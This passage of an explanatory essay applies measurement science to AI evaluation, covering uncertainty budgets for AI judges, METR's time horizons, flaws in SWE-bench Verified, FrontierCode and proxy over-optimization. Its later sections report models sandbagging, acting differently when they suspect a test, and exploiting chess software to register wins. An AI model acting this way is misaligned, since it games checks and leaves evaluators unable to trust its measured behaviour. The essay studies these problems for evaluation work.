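| Inspector measures the shaft | 4.8 µm | 5.0 µm |

Each total is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties up to that link. The last total, 5.0 µm, is the inspector's standard uncertainty of 0.005 mm. The total can only grow down the chain, but nearly all the growth comes at the bottom. The first two links contribute less than 0.01% of the final variance, so the shop would gain almost nothing by buying a better block. Each standard is so much more accurate than the instrument below it that the instrument's users can ignore the standard's errors.

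Anyone tracing a score to a reference standard has to account for drift. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes thermocouples, which measure temperature through a voltage. They degrade in great heat, and their readings shift by an unknown amount. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) built one with a small metal ingot inside. When the ingot melts, the reading pauses. The metal's melting point is already known, so the user can recalibrate the thermocouple without taking it out of the furnace.

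### A blood test without a common scale

HbA1c is a closer parallel to AI evaluation than length or temperature, which are measured in SI units. It is the share of a person's haemoglobin that has glucose attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. In the early 1990s, some laboratories counted all haemoglobin with sugar attached, while others counted only a fraction of it. A 1993 survey by the College of American Pathologists found that the same blood could give a result from about 4% to about 8%. Doctors now commonly aim for 7% or less in people with diabetes, so the choice of laboratory could determine whether a patient's diabetes seemed well controlled.

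Also in 1993, a trial with 1,441 patients showed that keeping HbA1c low reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Because the trial used a single laboratory method throughout, only that method's results had a known medical meaning. The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), founded in 1996, adopted the method as its reference. A network of laboratories maintains it, and manufacturers compare their instruments' results with the network's. To be certified today, an instrument must be within 5% of the reference result on at least 36 of 40 patient samples.

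*The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program* (Little et al., 2001) reports that by 2000 the average of every certified method was within 0.8 percentage points of the reference value, and that for most methods the variation between laboratories was below 5%. At a reading of 7%, a 5% variation is about a third of a percentage point.

The reference method was nevertheless wrong as chemistry, because it also counted other substances. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) later defined HbA1c by the exact place on the molecule where the glucose attaches, prepared pure material, and in 2002 approved a method for measuring it. The two scales are related by

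NGSP (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.15

A result of 7.0% on the NGSP scale is 53 mmol/mol, or 5.3%, on the IFCC scale. American doctors kept the older NGSP scale because the evidence about complications was reported on it, and laboratories convert between the two. HbA1c results became comparable by convention several years before anyone had a sound definition of HbA1c. The convention was useful because it came with evidence about what happened to patients at each value.

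### Reference materials that behave differently

Freeze-dried blood is a convenient reference material because it keeps for a long time and is easy to post, but some instruments that read fresh blood correctly misread it. If a manufacturer adjusted such an instrument to read the freeze-dried sample correctly, it would misread patients' blood. Metrologists call a reference material commutable if the relationship between two measurement methods' results is the same for the material as for real samples. NGSP avoids the problem by using patients' blood for its comparisons.

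For an AI judge, a benchmark item is commutable if the judge and the maintainers disagree on it in the way they disagree on real work. Suppose the coding company saves money by calibrating the judge on good patches that were deliberately broken. The judge catches 95% of these but only 62.5% of the bad patches the agent wrote, because the agent's mistakes look plausible. If the company used 0.95 instead of 0.625 in the Rogan–Gladen formula, it would estimate that maintainers would merge 78% of the agent's patches, when the correct figure is 64%.

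The company therefore needs labelled patches that the current agent wrote for ordinary bug reports. Fiedler's results showed that such patches can go out of date when the agent changes. A fixed benchmark goes out of date more slowly, but the longer it is used, the less its items resemble the tasks models are given and the output they produce in practice.

### How the first thermometer was possible

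HbA1c laboratories could start from methods that already worked, but the first people to validate a thermometer had no trusted one to compare it with. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang asks how they did it. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To test that, an experimenter has to know the true temperature at several points, which requires an already validated thermometer.

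Chang answers that people started with a poor standard and used it to build a better one. They began with sensations of hot and cold, which were good enough to show that liquid in a tube rises when things feel warmer. This gave them an instrument that could rank temperatures without numbers. With such instruments, experimenters looked for events that always happened at the same reading, such as ice melting and water boiling. Boiling turned out to be less constant than they had thought, and in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

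Fixing two points on a temperature scale doesn't settle the readings between them. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both ends differed by several degrees in the middle. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, because if two of them disagree in the same bath, at least one is wrong. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each standard builds on the one before and can later correct it, just as we now trust a thermometer over a cold hand when lukewarm water feels hot.

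Human judgments of quality could be a similar starting point if they are roughly consistent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this while checking the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without telling the maintainers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, but they rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so most of their disagreement with the original decisions was over finishing touches. They also worked on old versions of the code, without the projects' usual automatic checks.

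METR corrected for this by dividing every result by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, so it assumes the maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept one bad patch in 20, the score should be 46%. The 68% also comes from just 47 patches, which makes it uncertain by about 14 percentage points (*k* = 2). That is a large uncertainty for a reference, and METR's intervals don't include it. Neither problem undermines the main finding that SWE-bench's automatic tests pass about 24 percentage points more patches than the maintainers would merge.

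Iteration could improve on this where someone can later check a judgment's consequences. A maintainer who approves a patch is predicting that it won't cause trouble, and six months of bug reports will show whether it did. It is less clear what would correct a maintainer's taste in code, and where maintainers want different things, there may be no single value to approach. Regnault's test is of limited help because copies of an AI judge can agree perfectly and share the same bias. Temperature also stayed the same while physicists improved their thermometers, whereas METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write more of the code they review.

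### Four candidates for a reference

AI developers have tried several equivalents of the gauge block. The Epoch Capabilities Index in the last row, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Reference | What is fixed | What drifts | Is an uncertainty stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Instructions, choice of experts | People and their standards | Sometimes, as a rate of agreement |
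| "Gold" reward model | The model's weights | Its agreement with people | No; it counts as exact |
| Time tasks take people | A set of tasks and human times | The set, the analysis | Yes, but without the error in human times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores of two chosen models | All other scores, as data arrive | Yes, from resampling |

A gold reward model is a large reward model that researchers treat as the truth in experiments on smaller ones, so its error is zero by definition. Similarly, the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram until 2019 weighed exactly one kilogram whatever happened to it. Its official copies drifted from it by around 50 micrograms in a century, and nobody could tell whether the copies or the original had changed. A reward model's weights don't change with age, but researchers can only check how well the model represents human preferences by comparing it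 with people's labels.

METR's time horizons use a unit that anyone can understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and fits this curve to each model's results:

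*P*(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With β = 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks.

METR publishes an interval with each horizon estimate, and the intervals are wide. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out.

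These intervals mainly reflect the choice of tasks. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also estimated the error in the human times. It found that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions, 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Allowing for this noise might lower the longest horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

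ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a correction in the opposite direction. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, so even the sign of the overall correction is in doubt. The trend is much better supported than any single horizon estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another.

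The scale may also be uneven, like the alcohol thermometer's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

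The reference has also changed over time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to about a fifth. By May it was marking all readings above 16 hours as unreliable because it had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update, published in November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Expert opinion is again the reference for tasks such as designing a new AI evaluation, where METR's researchers scored the results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

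The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human completion times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes its method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). Two models that have never taken the same benchmark can then be compared through other models whose results link them. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch has to fix the scale by convention. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as thermometer makers assigned values to the freezing and boiling points of water.

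That makes scores comparable, as NGSP did for HbA1c, but no clinical trial links these scores to outcomes. The coding company can't tell from a score of 150 how many patches its maintainers would merge. Any flaws in the benchmarks used to calculate the index also affect its scores.

### When the reference itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, was a standard test of AI coding for about 18 months. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each problem includes the tests that accompanied the original human fix. Engineers chose the 500 from 1,699 candidates after three experts had read each candidate to screen out problems with unfair tests.

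OpenAI, which had organised that selection, re-examined it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

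The 59.4% applies to the problems that OpenAI audited, which it had picked because a model struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. METR's maintainers had found a wrongly rejected patch in only 1 of 27 problems. This is compatible with the 16%, because with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 19%.

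OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

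The two faults push the score in opposite directions, so it could look plausible even with both present. A rise from 75% to 81% might reflect better programming or better recall of the answers. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Cognition's FrontierCode uses the same measurand as the invented coding company, which is whether a maintainer would merge the patch. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer writes criteria and marks some as blockers. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns a weighted total. The maintainer then tries to cheat the criteria with a bad solution, checks that a good but unusual solution can pass,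 and writes four solutions of graded quality to check that the scores spread out properly.

The maintainers don't read the patches that AI models later submit. Tests and language models apply the criteria instead, so the score is traceable to a maintainer's written rules and not to a maintainer's decision. The four trial solutions also may not be commutable, since a person imitating a careless programmer may not make the mistakes an AI agent makes. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. They describe the 81% in one place as fewer bad patches accepted and in another as fewer errors of all kinds. In either case, a user can't get the uncertainty of a score from a relative figure.

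Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard by adding 43% more blockers. The best model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models compared. A score without a version number would therefore mean little. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the project merged, because reviewers found faults in the merged version. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code. This is a good example of Chang's iteration, since the benchmark's builders began with merge decisions as their standard and then corrected them through closer examination based on those decisions.

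### The coding agent's chain

The coding company's own chain has four links. The figures come from its uncertainty budget.

| Link | What it does | Standard uncertainty so far |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of maintainers | Stands in for all qualified maintainers | 0.030 |
| 200 labelled patches | Show how far the judge is from the panel | 0.044 |
| AI judge | Scores 400 more patches | 0.05 |
| Training reward | Judge's verdict on one patch | about 0.4 |

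The value in the last row is much larger because it describes a single patch instead of an average. The first three rows show the reverse of the machine shop's pattern, with the top of the chain, the panel and its labelled patches, accounting for about three quarters of the score's variance. The company could improve the reference by paying for more maintainers and more labels, and also by following merged patches for some months to see which ones cause bugs.

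It can also borrow the idea of the ingot in the thermocouple by mixing 50 patches with known labels into the judge's work every week. It will then notice when a software update changes the judge. The known patches would not show that the agent has started writing a new kind of patch, because they stay the same.

### Comparing laboratories

Two laboratories can each follow a careful procedure and still disagree. To find out, metrologists send the same object round several laboratories and compare the results, using the number

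*E*ₙ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

where the *U*s are expanded uncertainties with *k* = 2. A value beyond ±1 means that at least one laboratory has probably missed something. Suppose a second company tests the same agent with its own judge and panel and gets 0.80 ± 0.10, where the first got 0.64 ± 0.10. *E*ₙ is 1.13, so the two budgets can't easily both be right. The companies would first have to check that they had run the same agent. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, stress that such a score belongs to a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts.

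A comparison could also replace the company's guess about its panel with data. Suppose five panels read the same 200 patches and would merge 52%, 58%, 64%, 66% and 70% of them. The standard deviation of those rates is 0.07, more than twice the figure in the budget. Using it in the budget would change the result to 0.64 ± 0.16.

Exercises like this are rare for AI benchmarks. The results on Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, for instance, come from Cognition's own leaderboard, so they aren't a second measurement. The closest official equivalent so far is the joint testing that a network of national AI safety institutes has run since late 2024, in which several institutes evaluate the same model.

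National metrology institutes are at an earlier stage. NPL plans to offer AI testing services and supply standard data sets of known quality, but concedes that metrology's thoroughness makes it slow in a fast-moving field. NIST has opened an online Metrology Center that lists AI metrics and test methods. Anyone can propose an entry, and NIST states that a listing is not an endorsement or a validation. NIST sells food laboratories peanut butter with a certificate giving the amounts of fat and vitamins and the uncertainty of each, but the AI benchmarks in its catalogue have no such certificate.

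## Errors to which no number can be given

The coding company's result of 0.64 ± 0.10 comes from a budget with four rows. The company filled in each row by counting verdicts or setting limits from past experience, but for some errors it can do neither. "Would merge" may mean different things to different people, the judge may ignore something that matters, an effect nobody has thought of may distort the verdicts, and the agent may behave differently during a test. The ±0.10 doesn't include these errors, but a specification can still describe them.

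### An incompletely defined measurand

A real shaft is never perfectly round. If it measures 20.028 mm across in one direction and 20.034 mm in another, "the diameter" has no single value, and even a perfect micrometer could not find one. JCGM's vocabulary calls this definitional uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the measurand's definition. No measurement of that measurand can have a smaller uncertainty. An engineer can reduce it only by adding detail to the definition, for example by specifying the largest diameter along the length that sits in the bearing.

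The inspector can put a number on the shaft's definitional uncertainty by turning it and measuring it in every direction. This works because the possible meanings of "diameter" form a known set. Nobody has such a set for "coding ability". One developer might mean fixing reported bugs, while another includes designing new programs or explaining code to a beginner. An evaluator could calculate the spread of scores over ten definitions, but the result would depend on which ten were chosen.

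Social scientists have long worked with this problem because they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. They call these things constructs, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct its users intend it to measure. An arithmetic test made of long word problems may partly measure reading ability. Consistent results would not reveal this fault, because pupils could get the same marks every time they took the test.

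Keller and colleagues put construct validity first in their list of open questions about AI measurement. Evaluators often make claims about mathematical reasoning, for instance, when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering mathematics problems. Keller and colleagues also ask how to turn a concept like "AI-driven productivity" into something measurable in different fields. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that the gap between what is claimed and what is measured can be large. People read the score as a measure of programming skill, but it partly measured whether a model remembered the original fix. Even a correct error bar on the share of problems solved would not have accounted for this.

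### When people disagree about what is good

Adding detail to a definition helps only if people can agree on the detail. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that human preferences may not supply a single objective, because people and cultures interpret ideas such as truthfulness differently. Even one person's choices, they add, are often inconsistent, so no set of numerical values would reproduce them.

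Majority votes can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent. Suppose the agent writes three patches for the same bug, and three maintainers rank them from best to worst as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward that matched these votes would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A, which is impossible. More votes from the same people would not reveal a correct order.

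The company avoids such cycles by asking only whether a maintainer would merge each patch. The answers always give a percentage of patches merged, but maintainers may disagree in ways that this percentage doesn't show. Suppose half the maintainers are strict and would merge 50% of the patches, while the lenient half would merge 78%. The average is 64%, although no maintainer has that merge rate. If the lenient maintainers handled three quarters of the reviews, the average would be 71%.

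"Good for the user" can therefore have a single value only after someone has decided whose judgement counts and how to combine the judgements. Because that decision is not a measurement, it has no standard uncertainty. The specification can state the rule and, where groups differ as much as these two, give a separate score for each.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

Even when people agree on an objective, a designer can include only some of it in a reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the rest. In the model, a person wants more of each of *L* attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

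Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell, and it eventually fell whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

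The omitted attributes end at their lowest values because, as long as one is above its minimum, the system can reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

An example with two features from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Neth's features are happiness and beauty, but they could equally be properties of a patch. Let *x* be how well the patch works, which the judge checks, and *y* how easy the code is to maintain, which the judge ignores. The true objective is *x* + *y*. The agent's limited effort means that 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The agent starts at (3, 3) and might take this path:

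| Stage | *x* (the proxy) | *y* | *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare effort used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading *y* for *x* | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Further trading | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while the true objective peaks early. Near the end, the agent gives up about 19 units of *y* for each unit of *x*.

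To enter this error in a budget, the company would need to know how low *y* can go. Suppose the lowest value is −10 instead of zero, because code that nobody can follow may hide serious security flaws. The agent then finishes with *x* = 4.32 and a total of −5.68. The true outcome is worse than before by almost 10, but the final proxy score is only 0.07 higher, so the company could hardly use the judge's scores to tell the two cases apart.

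Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. It assumes compactness, which roughly means that continued change in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm. For an agent that starts at (2, 2), the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because *y* cannot fall below zero. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If we convert *x* + *y* into a score between 0 and 1 that keeps the same order of outcomes, the agent ends in the same corner, but the theorem no longer applies.

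Both criticisms of the theorem are correct, but neither makes an incomplete proxy safe. The agent that starts at (2, 2) can reach (4, 2), with a total of 6, before it has to give up any *y*. If training continues, the total falls to 4.25, which is over-optimization even though the company ends up better off than it started.

Neth also proposes a better condition, "Actual Balance", which holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. When it holds, complete optimization of the proxy leaves things worse than before, even where there is a limit to how bad they can get. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), so a company with a good agent has more to lose than a company with a poor one. The objection corrects Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and strengthens the case against a fixed proxy. But both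 versions describe only where optimization ends, and a real training run may stop long before that.

A small error in the proxy can cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a reward of *M* for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except at an intermediate step, which is worth nothing in itself but earns *M*/20. With *M* = 100 and a wait of 1,000 moves, the agent averages about 0.1 per move by pursuing the real goal and 5 by staying at the intermediate step, so it stays there and achieves nothing.

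Limiting how often the proxy may be wrong would not solve this. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a forum post that adapts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, considers a guarantee that two value functions rarely disagree by more than a set tolerance over a sample of possible worlds. A proxy could meet this guarantee and still exceed the tolerance in a single state, which the agent could then seek out.

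Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant. If the agent in Neth's example had to keep *y* at 3, it would stop at a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. The company would only have to notice when maintainability changes, without deciding what it is worth. Neth replies that designers often leave a feature out because they can't measure it. That is a serious limitation, but it does not apply to every omission. The company can easily check whether a patch deletes tests or adds a dependency on outside software, and it can make its result conditional on the patch doing neither.

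### Errors that nobody has recognised

A specification can list only the omissions its author knows about. Physicists have much more experience than AI developers of looking for hidden errors, and they still miss many. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, compared published values of the constants with later and better ones. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was found 15 years later to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In particle physics, six measurements of the degree of CP violation, a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, agreed reasonably well before 1973. More accurate measurements since then have differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains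 the difference.

The problem also affected the values that experts recommended after reviewing all the evidence. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (CCSP, 2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, redraws Henrion and Fischhoff's chart for the speed of light. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended value did not include today's value. The bar extended one standard deviation on each side, and about a third of such bars should miss, so a single miss would mean little. Missing for 25 years is harder to attribute to chance, especially as the recommended values were supposed to allow for every source of uncertainty.

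Larger surveys suggest that these famous cases are not exceptions. Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, wrote that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the estimated error. Youden thought such an estimate was little or no guide to the true error. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and divided the difference between each pair of results for the same quantity by their combined standard uncertainty. The table includes "key comparisons", in which national laboratories check their most important standards against each other.

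| Difference greater than | Key comparisons | Physical constants | Expected from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard uncertainties | 23% | 22% | 4.6% |
| 3 standard uncertainties | 13% | 14% | 0.27% |
| 5 standard uncertainties | 6.2% | 7.8% | 0.00006% |

Some of the excess comes from plain mistakes, and some from what Bailey calls "unknown unknowns". For the first five years of experiments at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, nobody considered that local trains might affect its magnetic field. Physicists then noticed strange variations in the field and traced them to current that leaked from the electric railway and flowed through the machine.

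Experience helps with some kinds of measurement. When Bailey looked only at the six national laboratories that had reported the most results, their measurements of physical standards such as mass and length had far fewer extreme disagreements. But the same laboratories showed no such improvement in chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon. Patches are more like salmon than mass standards, because a patch is also a complicated object with many properties that could disturb the result.

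Metrologists could widen every interval to match this record. In the key comparisons, an interval would need to be about three times as wide as under a normal distribution to cover 95% of the differences. The coding company's result would then be 0.64 ± 0.30, which is nearly useless. Nobody knows, either, whether a factor from national laboratories suits an AI judge. Wider intervals can also delay the discovery of errors. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, asks whether statements of uncertainty should favour safety over precision, and describes accuracy as something scientists achieve gradually by correcting errors. If Millikan had tripled his stated uncertainty, his value would have seemed consistent with the better one, and scientists would have had less reason to look for a fault.

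The coding company's correction happens to cover some unrecognised errors. If the judge marks down patches with long comments and the company doesn't know it, the comparison with the panel already includes the average effect on this agent's patches. The correction doesn't cover faults on the panel's side. If the web page on which the maintainers read patches hid all changes to configuration files, this could distort any of the 200 verdicts, and the company couldn't tell from its data. The company can't state the size of such an error, but it can list what it checked, such as the order of the patches, the time of day and the display, so that a later reader can see what it didn't check.

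### Systems that respond to being measured

An AI model can recognise a test from its content and may behave differently when it does, whereas a shaft has the same diameter whether or not anyone plans to measure it. Maier and colleagues list sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in an evaluation, among the behaviours that researchers have observed in controlled experiments.

When a model usually suspects that it is being tested, evaluators have few runs without suspicion to compare with the rest. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 40 runs in 1,000 would be free of suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its rate of bad behaviour without suspicion could be as high as 7%. Those 40 runs may also be unusual in other ways, and the model may have recognised the test in some of them without mentioning it.

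A model can also respond to the scoring rule instead of the task. In an experiment that Maier and colleagues cite, researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to beat a chess program. When the models inferred that they could not beat the program by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. A count of those wins would not measure skill at chess, and training that rewarded them would make the exploit more common.

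This error is not a random draw, because testing itself causes it. Suppose the coding agent hides an error message instead of fixing its cause in 1% of patches when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 20% of real tasks, the rate is 1.4% in testing and 8.2% in use. After 10,000 test runs, the company would report 1.4% ± 0.2%, and more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Vehicles that detected an official emissions test produced the same kind of error.

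An improved test does not provide a lasting correction either. The company could make its test tasks look more like real ones and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes, but that difference would apply only to this agent and this test, and further training could alter it.

AI systems can also change the standard people measure them against. Maier and colleagues describe how a recommendation system alters its users' behaviour over time, and therefore the data the system learns from. If maintainers' standards shifted in the same way, the agent's merge rate could rise even if the agent did not change.

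### Can a subjective probability fill the gap?

Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief could object that each of these errors can be given a number. Type B evaluation already allows a metrologist to use judgement where there are no repeated observations. An experienced engineer at the coding company could estimate a 5% chance that the judge has missed something disastrous. Refusing to give a figure does not remove the risk, and the company still has to decide whether to release the agent.

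Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance at what point a proxy will fail. They define the discrepancy as the proxy minus the true goal. According to recent mathematical work they review, the outcome of strong optimization depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the discrepancy or in the goal. Optimization stays useful if they are more common in the goal, but further optimization does harm if they are sufficiently more common in the discrepancy. A developer would need a mathematical description of the true goal to find out which is the case, and developers use proxies because they lack such a description.

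This argument shows that calibration data cannot identify the breaking point, but it leaves open whether someone could hold a reasonable belief about it. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default", which is close to a subjective probability. Their conclusion also concerns predicting the decline. The coding company can't write down what maintainers want, but it can ask them to read new patches during training and may notice the decline after it has begun.

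People are also poor at giving such probabilities, which is a more practical reason for doubt. CCSP's draft summarises experiments in which people estimated quantities that the researchers could check, such as the distance between two places. The true value should have fallen outside their extreme limits 2% of the time, but it did so 5% to 50% of the time. Metrologists can correct for overconfidence if they have a record of past estimates and outcomes, but no such record exists for the failure of AI judges under training.

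Even a good subjective probability does not belong in the uncertainty budget. Suppose the engineer is right about the 5%, and the true merge rate is 0.10 instead of 0.64 if the judge has failed. If the company included this possibility in the standard uncertainty, it would report about 0.61 ± 0.26. That interval is far too wide if the judge is sound, and it excludes the true value if the judge has failed. The company would inform its readers better by reporting that the merge rate is 0.64 ± 0.10 if certain conditions hold, and that its engineer sees a 5% chance that they do not. The first statement rests on data, while readers may want to replace the 5% with their own estimate.

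### Writing exclusions and conditions of validity

Calibration certificates already separate conditions from exclusions. A certificate for a gauge block may state that the length is valid at 20 °C, a condition the user can check. It may also state that the laboratory did not examine the block's flatness, which is an exclusion. The coding company can attach the same kinds of statement to its result of 0.64 ± 0.10.

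| Source of error | Condition of validity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "would merge" | A qualified maintainer decides after an ordinary review, and all maintainers count equally | Usefulness to the program's users; other kinds of coding |
| Omitted features | The patch deletes no tests, adds no dependencies and has at most 300 lines | Ease of maintenance in later years; security flaws that an ordinary review would miss |
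| Unrecognised effects | The agent, judge and prompt have not changed, and the weekly check with 50 known patches shows no shift | Any effect missing from the attached list of checks |
| Response to testing | Maintainers merge patches from real use at a rate that agrees with the test | Behaviour in situations that neither the test nor the sample from real use contains |

The limit is 300 lines because none of the 200 patches the panel read was longer. For a patch of 450 lines, the company has no result, rather than a result with a larger uncertainty. It also has no result when a condition fails for the whole agent. After an update to the judge, for example, the company should withdraw the 0.64 until maintainers have compared the new judge's verdicts with their own.

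Each condition also needs a check with a known sensitivity. If maintainers read 100 patches from real use every month, sampling alone gives the merge rate an uncertainty of about ±0.10, so they could detect only a difference of at least about 0.14 from the test result. If the agent hid error messages in 8% of its patches, the same 100 patches would almost certainly include some of these cases. If it did so in only 0.5%, the maintainers would have a 61% chance of seeing none.

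## Setting the tolerance and the rule for passing

The coding company will release its agent only if maintainers would merge at least 60% of its patches. The company calculated this limit from the maintainers' time. A maintainer spends 30 minutes reviewing a patch, good or bad, and a patch worth merging saves 50 minutes of programming. At a merge rate of 0.60, the agent saves an average of 0.60 × 50 = 30 minutes per patch, which equals the review time. Below that rate, reviewing the patches would take maintainers more time than the agent saves.

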